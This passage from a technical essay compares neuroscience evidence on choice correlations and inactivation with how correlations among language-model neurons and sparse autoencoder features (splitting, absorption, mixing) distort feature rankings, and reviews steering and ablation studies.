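Since $\vartheta$ is the same for every neuron, ranking neurons by choice correlation now ranks them by how much information each carries alone, whatever their weights. Suppose two neurons have variance 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8, and only the first responds to the stimulus. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, like those of the weapons and history units. The second neuron has a choice correlation of zero because it carries no information alone, but losing it would raise the animal's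 threshold by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 1.

Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, point out that this relationship provides a practical test of optimal readout because an experimenter can record the neurons one at a time. The test does not cover neurons that carry information only in combination, like the two units in the earlier example that determine refusal only together.

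### High scores in VIP, a deficit from MSTd

*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which neurons' scores conflict with the results of interventions. Monkeys sat on a moving platform in front of a screen and reported whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. They felt the motion in the vestibular condition and saw matching motion on the screen in the visual condition. The data came from 129 neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and 88 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP).

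The median choice correlation was significantly higher in VIP than in MSTd in both conditions, although neurons in the two areas had similar thresholds. In the vestibular condition, choice correlations in MSTd were 1.11 times the values expected from optimal readout, which is consistent with a ratio of 1, while those in VIP were 2.37 times the expected values. Pitkow et al. (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, had also found that MSTd was consistent with near-optimal readout and that choice correlations in VIP were unusually large.

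Experimenters then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. The monkeys' thresholds rose substantially when MSTd was silenced but did not change significantly when VIP was. The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also injected muscimol at VIP sites where they had found high choice correlations, and got similar results. Ranking these 217 neurons by choice correlation would favour VIP, even though the monkeys apparently did not need it.

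### Two opposite explanations

VIP might still contribute. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues treat each area as supplying its own estimate of heading, which the brain combines with weights $a_M$ for MSTd and $a_V$ for VIP that add up to 1. The variance of the combined estimate is

$$\vartheta^2 = a_M^2\,\varepsilon_{MM} + a_V^2\,\varepsilon_{VV} + 2a_Ma_V\,\varepsilon_{MV}$$

where $\varepsilon_{MM}$ and $\varepsilon_{VV}$ are the variances of the two estimates and $\varepsilon_{MV}$ is their covariance. Inactivating VIP sets $a_V$ to 0 and $a_M$ to 1.

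They fitted two models of the noise. In the extensive-information model, noise follows the pattern that experimenters have measured between pairs of neurons, and adding neurons keeps adding information. In the limited-information model, the areas also inherit noise from their inputs. This noise looks exactly like a real change in heading, so averaging over more neurons cannot remove it, and the two areas share some of it. The models lead to opposite conclusions about VIP (the thresholds here follow from the fitted median values for the vestibular condition):

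| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of MSTd's estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Variance of VIP's estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance of the two estimates | 0 | 10 |
| Weight of MSTd relative to VIP | 0.8 | 14 |
| Threshold with both areas active | 4.1° | 2.4° |
| Threshold without VIP | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Threshold without MSTd | 6.7° | 6.2° |

Both models reproduce the experimental pattern. In the extensive-information model, the brain relies heavily on VIP, more than it should given VIP's noise. Removing VIP leaves it with too little weight, which happens to impair performance about as much as the excess weight did. In the limited-information model, VIP has so little weight that removing it hardly affects performance.

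The choice between them depends on the noise, because something must produce VIP's high choice correlations. The covariance of VIP's estimate with the combined one is $a_V\varepsilon_{VV} + a_M\varepsilon_{MV}$. With no shared noise, the second term is zero, and only a large weight on VIP can produce a high choice correlation. In the limited-information model, the first term is about 2.5 and the second about 9.3, so most of VIP's choice correlation comes from noise it shares with MSTd.

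Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe VIP as underweighted in the limited-information model. But with their median values, the best weights would be about 1.22 for MSTd and −0.22 for VIP. VIP's weight is negative because the covariance of 10 exceeds MSTd's variance of 5. VIP would be most useful as a suppressor that removes shared noise, but this would lower the threshold only to about 2.0 degrees.

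They consider the limited-information model much more likely. It implies that the monkeys use about 80% of the available information, whereas under the extensive-information model they would use less than 1% with only 1,000 neurons. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, later reported signs of information-limiting noise in large populations of neurons. Evidence from stimulation also supports the limited-information model. The review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* reports that weak electrical currents in MSTd shift monkeys' judgements of visual heading, but currents in VIP have no significant effect. If VIP had more than half the weight, stimulating it should bias the choices, at least if the stimulated neurons favour the same heading.

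Two further experiments could distinguish the models without measuring noise correlations. Under the extensive-information model, partly inactivating VIP should improve performance, lowering the threshold to about 3.4 degrees at best, and fully inactivating it should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. The limited-information model predicts little change in either performance or choice correlations.

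### Choice signals before and after inactivation

*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) compares choice signals before and after muscimol silenced the area that carried them. It reanalyses 14 sessions with four monkeys. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots while electrodes recorded from MT, a motion-sensitive visual area. The other two judged shapes during recordings from V4, another visual area. Muscimol made performance worse in both tasks, so both areas contribute to the decisions.

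A silenced neuron doesn't fire, so its choice probability cannot be calculated. Hou and colleagues therefore used local field potentials, slower voltage signals that partly reflect the input to an area and persist when its neurons stop firing. They calculated a choice probability from the strength of this signal in different frequency bands, using stimuli that the monkeys judged with similar accuracy before and after the drug.

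| Frequency band | Choice probability before | Choice probability after |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The high-gamma signal fell to chance, while the low-gamma signal did not change significantly. Below 30 Hz, the results varied between monkeys and partly reflected whether the previous trial had earned a reward. The timing of the signals did not distinguish the bands.

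The low-gamma result is strong evidence that activity in an area can predict a choice without helping to cause it, because the silenced neurons could no longer send signals to other neurons. Hou and colleagues suggest that this signal comes from feedback or from noise shared with other areas. They interpret the high-gamma signal as a causal contribution, but its disappearance is weaker evidence of causation. High gamma closely tracks local firing, so silencing the neurons would also abolish a high-gamma signal that only reflected feedback to them.

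### How far the comparison with language models goes

Two opposite explanations could fit the same data because nobody had measured the noise correlations between MSTd and VIP. In a language model, a researcher can record every unit on the same prompts and at least estimate the covariances that matter. But a model's activations on a fixed prompt are normally the same on every run, so correlations between units come from differences between prompts rather than from noise. The algebra still applies, but without a fixed stimulus, a unit can correlate with the label simply because both depend on the text.

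Feedback can make a neuron's activity correlate with a decision it did not help produce. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that simple feedback cannot explain the choice correlations in VIP, because it would pull them towards the values expected under optimal readout, and they are about twice that large. In a transformer, later layers cannot affect earlier ones on the same token, but the model reads the tokens it has already written. A score computed over generated tokens, as in CorrSteer, can therefore favour units that respond to the part of the answer already written.

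Brains also adapt to inactivation. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. This biased two monkeys against that direction, but the bias faded over tens of minutes and was largely absent when the stimulus lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes a similar recovery in parietal cortex, both over a few hundred trials and across days. Hou and colleagues began testing their monkeys 40 to 50 minutes after the infusion, a delay that could conceal an initial deficit. A language model with fixed weights cannot relearn this way, although its later components can compensate within a single run.

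Muscimol also silences all the neurons near the injection, whatever their choice correlations, so the heading experiments compare two areas and do not show whether neurons with high choice correlations matter more than their neighbours within one area. Even Fetsch and colleagues suppressed clusters rather than single cells. The readout formula predicts that a neuron can have a large weight and a choice correlation of zero, but none of these experiments isolated such a neuron.

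## Why neurons and sparse features are correlated

Suppression and masking by proxies happen only if units are correlated. Units in a language model are correlated because they respond to many of the same things. This overlap arises differently in neurons than in sparse features, so screening also fails differently for each.

### Neurons

Every neuron in a layer reads the same vector from the residual stream. If that vector has covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over the prompts, two neurons with input weights $u_j$ and $u_k$ have a covariance, before their nonlinearity, of

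$$u_j^\top \Sigma\, u_k$$

Two neurons are uncorrelated only if they read uncorrelated parts of the input vector. Neurons with nearly the same input weights have nearly the same activations and scores, so a group of them can fill a short list and keep other neurons off it.

Superposition also makes neurons correlated, because several concepts share each neuron. Suppose one neuron holds the sum $A + B$ of two independent concepts with variance 1, and another neuron holds only $B$. The neurons have a correlation of 0.71 even though the concepts are uncorrelated. As with the heartbeat channel, a later layer that needs $A$ has to subtract the second neuron from the first, but a screen gives the second neuron a score of zero. The network itself created this distractor by packing two concepts into one neuron.

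Superposition also lowers individual neurons' scores. In the extreme case, a layer spreads each of $d$ independent concepts evenly over all its neurons. Each neuron's correlation with any one concept is then $1/\sqrt d$ in absolute value, however many neurons there are. With 10,000 concepts, this correlation is 0.01, which is less than the random error of about 0.016 in a correlation over 4,000 prompts.

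Real concepts are correlated, and networks can exploit this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, using far fewer dimensions than words. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, related words received overlapping directions. The directions for the months formed a circle, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference, to distinguish it from incidental interference between unrelated concepts. If language models do the same, a neuron that represents one concept also tends to represent the concepts that usually occur with it, which makes it a likely proxy for them.

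### Concepts that occur together

Sparse features are supposed to separate the concepts, but the concepts themselves still occur together in text. A convenient measure is the phi coefficient. If two features fire on shares $p$ and $q$ of the prompts, and together on a share $s$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, so it plays the role of $r_{jk}$ in the covariance formula.

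Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, recorded which of 16,000 features in layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents. When they sorted the features into two groups by phi, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third group split the prose features between short messages or dialogue and long scientific papers. The groups also matched the features' directions far better than chance.

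The type of document alone can therefore make unrelated features correlated. Suppose half of the prompts are code, and two features each fire independently on a fifth of the code prompts and never on other prompts. Their phi coefficient is 0.11. If the behaviour is more common on code, both features score well even if neither affects the behaviour. Using only code prompts removes this correlation, much as neuroscientists remove the influence of the stimulus by holding it fixed.

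The correlation also depends on how a researcher reduces a unit's activations on each prompt to one number. A feature for "Golden" and a feature for "Gate" may never fire on the same token. But if most prompts that contain one word also contain the other, their maximum activations over each prompt are strongly correlated.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary often divides one concept among several features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues, in which one San Francisco feature became two in a dictionary four times the size and eleven in one 34 times the size. It also reports five coffee features in one layer of a single SAE. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L".

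Splitting lowers each feature's score. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when a concept is present, which happens on a share $p$ of prompts, and one of the split features fires on a share $q$, all of them prompts with the concept. Its correlation with the label is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)\,p}}$$

If the concept is present on half of the prompts, a single feature for it has a correlation of 1. If that feature is split into equal parts that never fire together, each part has a correlation of 0.58 when there are two parts and 0.22 when there are eleven. Yet each part has the same effect on the prompts where it fires as the undivided feature would. Stronger features for other concepts can easily mask the parts by outranking them.

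Features that never fire together are negatively correlated, which also causes mild suppression. In this example, the other parts reduce each part's covariance to $(1-p)/(1-q)$ of its own contribution. This fraction is about half for the eleven parts and nearly 1 for a rare concept. The covariance never reaches zero or changes sign.

Coffee features that overlap behave differently. They tend to score well together, so they take up several places on the list.

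Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, looked for such losses in a sentiment task on Gemma-2 2B. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and compared its direction with each feature's direction. Similarity fell roughly exponentially with a feature's rank, but several low-ranked features were still closely aligned with the classifier. They attribute this to splitting. Adding similar features to the selection improved steering in most of their tests. But similar directions alone don't show that the features came from one concept.

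### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature does not fire wherever a more specific one does. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

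Chanin and colleagues then found that zeroing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore encoded the first letter as well as the word.

The cause is the pressure to use few active features on each input. Chanin and colleagues used a toy model with four concepts, one of which occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the common one. The SAE learned one feature for the common concept that was inactive whenever the rarer concept was present, and a second feature whose direction was the sum of the two concepts' directions.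 When both concepts are present, this rebuilds the input just as well with one active feature instead of two.

With the common concept as the label, the formula above gives the general feature a correlation of 0.87 and the specific one 0.40. A feature for a single word has a much lower correlation. If 10% of the words start with S and 0.1% are "short", the "short" feature has a correlation of about 0.09 with the letter, although it supplies the whole effect on that word. It is easily masked, and someone who sees it on a list might dismiss it as a feature for one word.

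Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. They could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

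*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which the dictionary keeps one direction for a family such as fruit and loses the separate features for apple and pear. For $k$ active members whose distinct parts have size $\alpha$, it derives a transition at a sparsity penalty of $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$. No ranking of features can then recover apple, because the dictionary has no feature for it.

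### Mixing

An SAE can also blend concepts that are merely correlated. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies SAEs whose L0, the average number of features active on a token, is too low.

Their toy model has five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each is present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. The first concept has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the first concept, even though training started from the correct solution. With correlations of −0.4, the component was negative.

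Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 with the L0 at 1.8. The mixing always had the same sign as the correlation and grew as the correlation got stronger, with no mixing at zero correlation. Lowering the L0 made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the features barely resembled the concepts.

They also prove that mixing concepts within a feature lowers reconstruction error when the L0 is too low. In their two-concept example, the first concept occurs alone 40% of the time and together with the second another 40%, and only one feature may fire. A feature that represents only the first concept misses the second whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. By their formulas, an equal blend of the two reconstructs the joint case perfectly and lowers the average error to 0.2. In a larger toy model with 50 concepts, an SAE with mixed features had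 an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same low L0.

Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but many public SAEs probably have an L0 that is too low. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, small groups of features classified text best at an L0 of around 200, whereas values below 100 are very common in public SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that raising the correlations between concepts in synthetic data made individual features worse at detecting them, but superposition and hierarchy probably mattered more.

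Mixing affects screening in an unusual way, because it changes a feature's effect as well as its activation. Suppose feature $j$ has absorbed a component $m$ of concept $k$'s direction. If the two pure directions have effects $b_j$ and $b_k$ on the output, then raising the feature by 1 changes the output by

$$b_j + m\,b_k$$

This has the same form as the covariance formula, with $m$ in place of the correlation, and $m$ has the same sign as the correlation. If the history feature from the refusal example included 0.3 of the weapons direction, its effect would shrink from −0.8 to −0.5. With the same mixing, an inert proxy for weapons would gain a real effect of 0.3. Mixing therefore moves a feature's effect in the same direction as correlation moves its score. A screen may then look accurate in intervention tests because the dictionary has blended the concepts.

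### Matching features that never fire

A feature can also have the right direction for a concept without ever responding to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited SAEs trained on a toy model that compresses 32 independent concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, then presented the concept alone and zeroed the matching feature. Bal divided the fall in that concept's output by the average change in the other concepts' outputs, and calls this ratio ablation specificity.

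Across a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, match similarity had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of this ratio. A repeat of the audit, counting only features that fired, gave correlations of 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the degraded one. Similar directions are therefore weaker evidence of an effect when the SAE is poor.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features never fired in 500 presentations of the concept alone. Bal describes these in the abstract as having met the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only one of the 17 did. In the repeat, which applied the standard first, 3 of the 18 features that met it never fired.

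The good SAE had two silent matches, both with a similarity above 0.999. In each case, the toy model represented two concepts with exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for both. The feature could take only positive values, so it fired for one concept and never for the other. Forcing it to a negative value still produced the silent concept in the output, with little effect on other concepts.

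Co-occurrence can't explain this, because the concepts were independent. A marginal score would miss the shared feature because the feature's activation contains almost no information about the silent concept, not because of suppression or masking. A joint regression on the activations would miss it too. Bal did not test screening, because the audit chose features by direction rather than by activation.

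Bal also ran a small check on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Seven concepts matched a feature above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Measured correlations

Few measurements of correlation between features in real SAEs are available, and most are counts of how often features fire together. The most detailed come from Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who counted features active on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. They compared how often each pair fired together with the rate expected if the two features were independent, which is the product of their separate rates. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some more often. Most features were isolated, but a small fraction formed clusters. In one cluster, a feature for "some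 of" and a feature for "all of" both fire on "many of". In GPT-2 small, the clusters became smaller as the dictionary grew from 768 to 49,152 features.

Clarke and colleagues removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 features, so an "isolated" feature here can still be weakly correlated with others. Enough weak correlations can distort a score. They also counted only features that fire together on a single token, which misses features that fire on different words in the same prompt.

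Other measurements are consistent with this. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that most of 100 random feature pairs had little tendency to occur together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found about 21 features active at once, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between their directions. This similarity does not measure how correlated their activations are. *MetaSAEs* (2026) tried to train less entangled features and tracked phi between them, but the changes on Gemma 2 9B were small and mixed.

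None of these results gives the average correlation or the largest eigenvalue in Fan and Lv's collinearity condition. Both are hard to estimate because correlations based on only a few joint activations may be spurious, as *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns. If two features each fire on 4 of 4,000 prompts, firing together on just one gives them a phi coefficient of 0.25. In a dictionary of 16,000 such features, about half a million pairs would reach that value by chance.

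### Which sources cause suppression and which cause masking

Two sparse features nearly always have to be positively correlated and have opposite effects for strong suppression to occur between them. Negative correlations are too weak to produce it, because two features that each fire on 1% of prompts can't have a correlation below about −0.01, even if they never fire together.

Exceptions to a general rule meet both requirements. Suppose 10% of prompts mention weapons, a fifth of those are about toy guns, and a model refuses every weapons prompt except the toy-gun ones. Refusal then equals the weapons feature minus the toy-gun feature. On the standardised scale, the toy-gun feature has a joint weight of −0.52, but its correlation with refusal is only −0.04. A cooking feature that fires on 2% of prompts and never on refused ones has the same correlation.

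With absorption, the toy-gun feature would take over the weapons direction on toy-gun prompts, so its direction would contain both the push towards refusal and the push against it. These would cancel, so zeroing the feature would do nothing and screening it out would be correct. But no single feature's effect would show that the model makes an exception for toy guns.

| Source of correlation | Suppression | Masking |
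|---|---|---|
| Neurons with similar inputs | only if their effects are opposed | yes, duplicates fill the list |
| Superposition in neurons | yes, when the model subtracts one neuron from another | yes, each neuron's score is diluted |
| Concepts that occur together | yes, if their effects are opposed | yes, through proxies |
| Splitting | mild, without a change of sign | yes, each part's score is diluted |
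| Absorption | mild, and it can remove suppression due to exceptions | yes, the specific feature scores low |
| Mixing | not by itself, since it changes the effect too | not by itself |
| Opposite concepts sharing a feature | no, the feature is silent for one of them | no |

Researchers have observed splitting and absorption in real dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues showed through interventions that an absorbing feature can carry the effect. The suppression in the table, however, is a prediction from the covariance formula. None of these studies compared features' marginal scores with their joint weights in a language model.

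## Rankings of neurons and sparse features tested by intervention

Several studies have tested rankings by intervention, which is a more direct check than joint weights. What these studies can show about missed units depends on the score, the intervention and, most of all, whether they also intervened on low-ranked units.

### Neurons in multilingual models

In an early comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov tested three ways of ranking neurons in M-BERT, a multilingual language model whose layers each represent a word with 768 neurons. They ranked the neurons for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. The marginal ranking used the difference between a neuron's mean values for, say, past and present tense. The other two rankings came from joint models. One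 used the size of each neuron's weight in a linear classifier trained on all the neurons, and the other repeatedly added the neuron that most improved a probabilistic classifier.

They then pushed the top neurons towards the other value of the attribute, trying to turn "sleeps" into "slept", for example. This succeeded only if the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute. For Spanish gender at layer 2, the marginal ranking's success rate levelled off at 37% of words with 50 neurons, the linear classifier's at 29% with 50, and the other joint ranking's at 25% with 80.

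The main results cover nine cases: English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each at three layers. The marginal ranking needed the fewest neurons in eight cases and tied in the ninth. But it had the highest success rate in only five, and the linear classifier's ranking did better in the other four, including all three for English tense. These results are evidence against the assumption that a joint ranking finds more causally relevant neurons than a marginal one.

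However, the intervention itself favours the marginal ranking. It changes neuron $j$ as follows:

$$x_j \to x_j + \alpha_j\,(\bar x'_j - \bar x_j)$$

Here $\bar x_j$ and $\bar x'_j$ are the neuron's mean values for the current and the desired value of the attribute, and $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the bottom one. The intervention therefore makes the largest changes to neurons with large mean differences, which the marginal ranking puts first. It doesn't change a neuron whose two means are equal, however strongly that neuron affects the output. The history unit with weight −0.8 would be such a neuron, so a joint ranking that correctly put it near the top would score no better in this test for doing so.

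Pushing neurons, starting from the bottom of the rankings, had no effect on the output. This is little evidence that low-ranked neurons are causally irrelevant, because those at the bottom of the marginal ranking have almost no mean difference, so the push hardly changed their activations.

Antverg and Belinkov also tried zeroing, which doesn't depend on mean differences, and found no clear difference between the rankings. They could usually zero about 400 neurons at layer 2 without changing the output. In some cases, zeroing from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. The marginal ranking's advantage therefore appeared only under the intervention that favours it. That advantage also varied by model. The marginal and linear rankings did about equally well in XLM-R, another multilingual model, but the marginal ranking was ahead again in single-language models.

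Later work has not settled the question. Liu and colleagues steered whole activation vectors, either along the difference between two groups' means or along the weights of a linear classifier. Each method steers along the direction it finds, so the test doesn't favour the mean difference in the same way. The classifier's direction did better in four of six comparisons, by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points. In the other two, both on Gemma-2 2B, it was hardly better than no steering, while the mean difference raised the success rate by 8 and 19 points.

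This may be because a classifier's weights include corrections for distractors, as in the heartbeat example. These weights help to read a signal, but adding them to the activations can shift the activations in directions they rarely move.

### Replacing top-ranked sparse features

Liu and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a marginal ranking of sparse features can be improved. They tested four marginal scores: the differences in mean activation and in activation frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information. They steered Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B towards positive sentiment, less toxic text, or answers based on a supplied passage that contradicts the model's memory.

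In one experiment on Gemma-2 2B, researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100.

This is weak evidence, because the best of 32 noisy results will usually look good. If the mixed sets and the original set were equally effective and all 33 results differed only by random error, at least one mixed set would beat the original 32 times in 33, or 97% of the time. Even if the mixed sets were worse on average by one standard deviation of that error, at least one would still beat the original about 83% of the time. A better test would choose the best mixed set on some prompts and compare it with the original on new ones.

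The result also provides little evidence about the features that a screen usually discards, because the replacements all ranked in the top 150 of a dictionary of about 65,000, within the highest-scoring 0.25% of features.

### Adding the neighbours of top features

A second experiment, with better controls, tests neighbour-integrated feature selection, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose for feature splitting. The method starts with a pool of top-ranked features larger than the final list. It goes down the ranking until the list is full, adding for each core feature the pool features with the most similar directions. Neighbours that are less similar to the core features get less weight.

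Adding neighbours to the rankings raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models, three tasks and four scores. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 points, with a median of about 1.2, and 17 were significant at the lenient threshold of $p<0.1$. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for the mean-difference ranking on Llama-2 7B. On a third, larger model, Gemma 3 12B, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2.8 points.

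Liu and colleagues also checked whether any extra features would do as well as neighbours. On the toxicity task, neighbours beat random features from the same pool by 2 to 6 points. Selecting ten times as many features by score alone did worse than the original list. Longer lists could still recover masked features, because the experiment steered every feature on the longer list, including any inert or harmful ones, whereas a researcher would normally test the features and drop the bad ones.

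These results fit masking, since less useful features with higher scores seem to have displaced useful ones. But the gain from adding neighbours could also come from stronger steering, because a feature whose direction is similar to a core feature's pushes the model further in the core feature's direction. Steering the core features harder, without neighbours, would test this.

Liu and colleagues' examples also cast doubt on splitting as the explanation. A core feature for medical test results has a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. A core feature for anger has a neighbour for profanity, which is a much more sensible match, but their similarity is only 0.20.

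Every neighbour must come from the high-scoring pool, so the method cannot recover a feature with a score near zero, and the experiment does not test suppression.

### Steering or removing features one at a time

Steering features one at a time shows more clearly whether a feature's rank matches its effect. Zhang and colleagues ranked features by their mutual information with whether a model followed a supplied passage, then steered each selected feature separately on 200 examples. At layer 30 of Gemma-2 9B, features with weak effects ranked above the most useful one. Steering some features alone worked better than steering all the selected features together, though that comparison also depends on how strongly each method steers.

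They suggest that a strong feature activates several weak ones, which then also correlate with the behaviour. The weak features would be proxies and could mask other useful features. To address this, they steer each candidate, record which other features become more active, and prefer candidates that many other candidates activate. They finally steer only 8 to 15 features, spread over a few layers.

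Across three models and two datasets, this raised average accuracy from 57% with the mutual-information method to 67%. More than half of the improvement came from Gemma-2 9B on one dataset, where accuracy rose from 43% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 43% baseline to a poor choice of layers, so a large part of the gain may have little to do with how features are ranked within a layer.

The length of the initial list also mattered. Zhang and colleagues normally considered the top 10 features at each layer. When they considered only the top 5, the number of corrected answers out of 200 fell from 141 to 114 in Llama-3 8B, but only from 150 to 148 in Gemma-2 9B. Some features ranked sixth to tenth were therefore useful in Llama. Lists of 15 to 30 did slightly worse than lists of 10 in both models. The experiment tested no features below rank 30, although each layer has 131,000.

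*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that the most selective features in GPT-2 small did not have the largest effects when removed. Selectivity was measured on the indirect object identification task as how much more a feature fires when a particular name is the right answer. Among the ten highest-scoring features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was −0.56. With only ten features, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the true correlation could be zero. A score that predicts effects well across a whole dictionary can also correlate weakly with them among the top scorers, because their scores differ little compared with the full range.

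Munigety also removed fifteen of these features together, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so other features may carry the same information, or later components may compensate. The study didn't test low-ranked features, so it doesn't show which other features might carry the information.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) found an even weaker effect in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They studied calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and selected 300 sparse features by activation frequency and correlation with the model's errors in confidence. Removing a single feature changed calibration error by only 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering with the 50 to 300 features that had the largest removal effects didn't help.

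Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is distributed over many units. They contrast the sparse features with a joint classifier that reads a whole layer and improved calibration considerably. But this classifier corrects the model's final answer probabilities without changing its activations, so its success shows that the layer contains the information, not which units the model uses. The results could also be explained by redundancy among the features or, since all 300 had passed the same screen, by that screen missing the important ones.

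### Features that respond and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, avoided the selection problem by drawing 100 features at random from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes. The feature's *input score* is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear among these 20. Its *output score* measures how much more likely the highest-ranked of these 20 tokens becomes after strengthening the feature on a neutral prompt.

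Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. One feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B made the model write about hair and had an output score of 0.81. Its input score was zero because the tokens that activated it most strongly included none of the hair-related tokens it promoted.

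This suggests that screening can miss units even when they aren't correlated with each other. Screening for features that fire on text about hair could easily miss this one, because it influences the next word and may not fire on the word "hair" itself. Screening against a label for whether the model goes on to mention hair might catch it. Arad and colleagues did not score features against labels, so this remains a prediction.

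They also found that discarding features with low output scores improved steering, raising the average number of promoted tokens in the generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published results for sparse features. The improvement over their own unfiltered run was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered average therefore covers fewer and probably easier concepts than the averages for competing methods.

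A feature's direction also helps predict how strongly it must be steered to change a model's behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 points. Features with many similar directions nearby tended to need less steering. The strongest correlation was −0.55, at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, while the correlations in Llama-3.1 8B were only about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, the relationship disappeared among the features that reached the 10-point threshold.

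The likely reason is that pushing one feature also moves the model in the direction of neighbouring features. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than those of features that needed a large push. A feature can therefore appear effective mainly because of its neighbours.

Khan and colleagues had already screened these features by keeping the 300 whose activation frequency differed most between harmful and neutral prompts, then dropping those with little effect on the output. Of the 75 features left at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, 59 never fired on the 99 reference prompts, which came from the same pool as the selection prompts. Yet 73 of the 75 raised refusals by at least 10 points when steered strongly enough. Features that never fired may be able to cause refusal without playing any part in the model's ordinary refusals. Khan and colleagues did not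 steer random features for comparison, so it is also unclear whether random features would have similar effects.

### What a later intervention can repair

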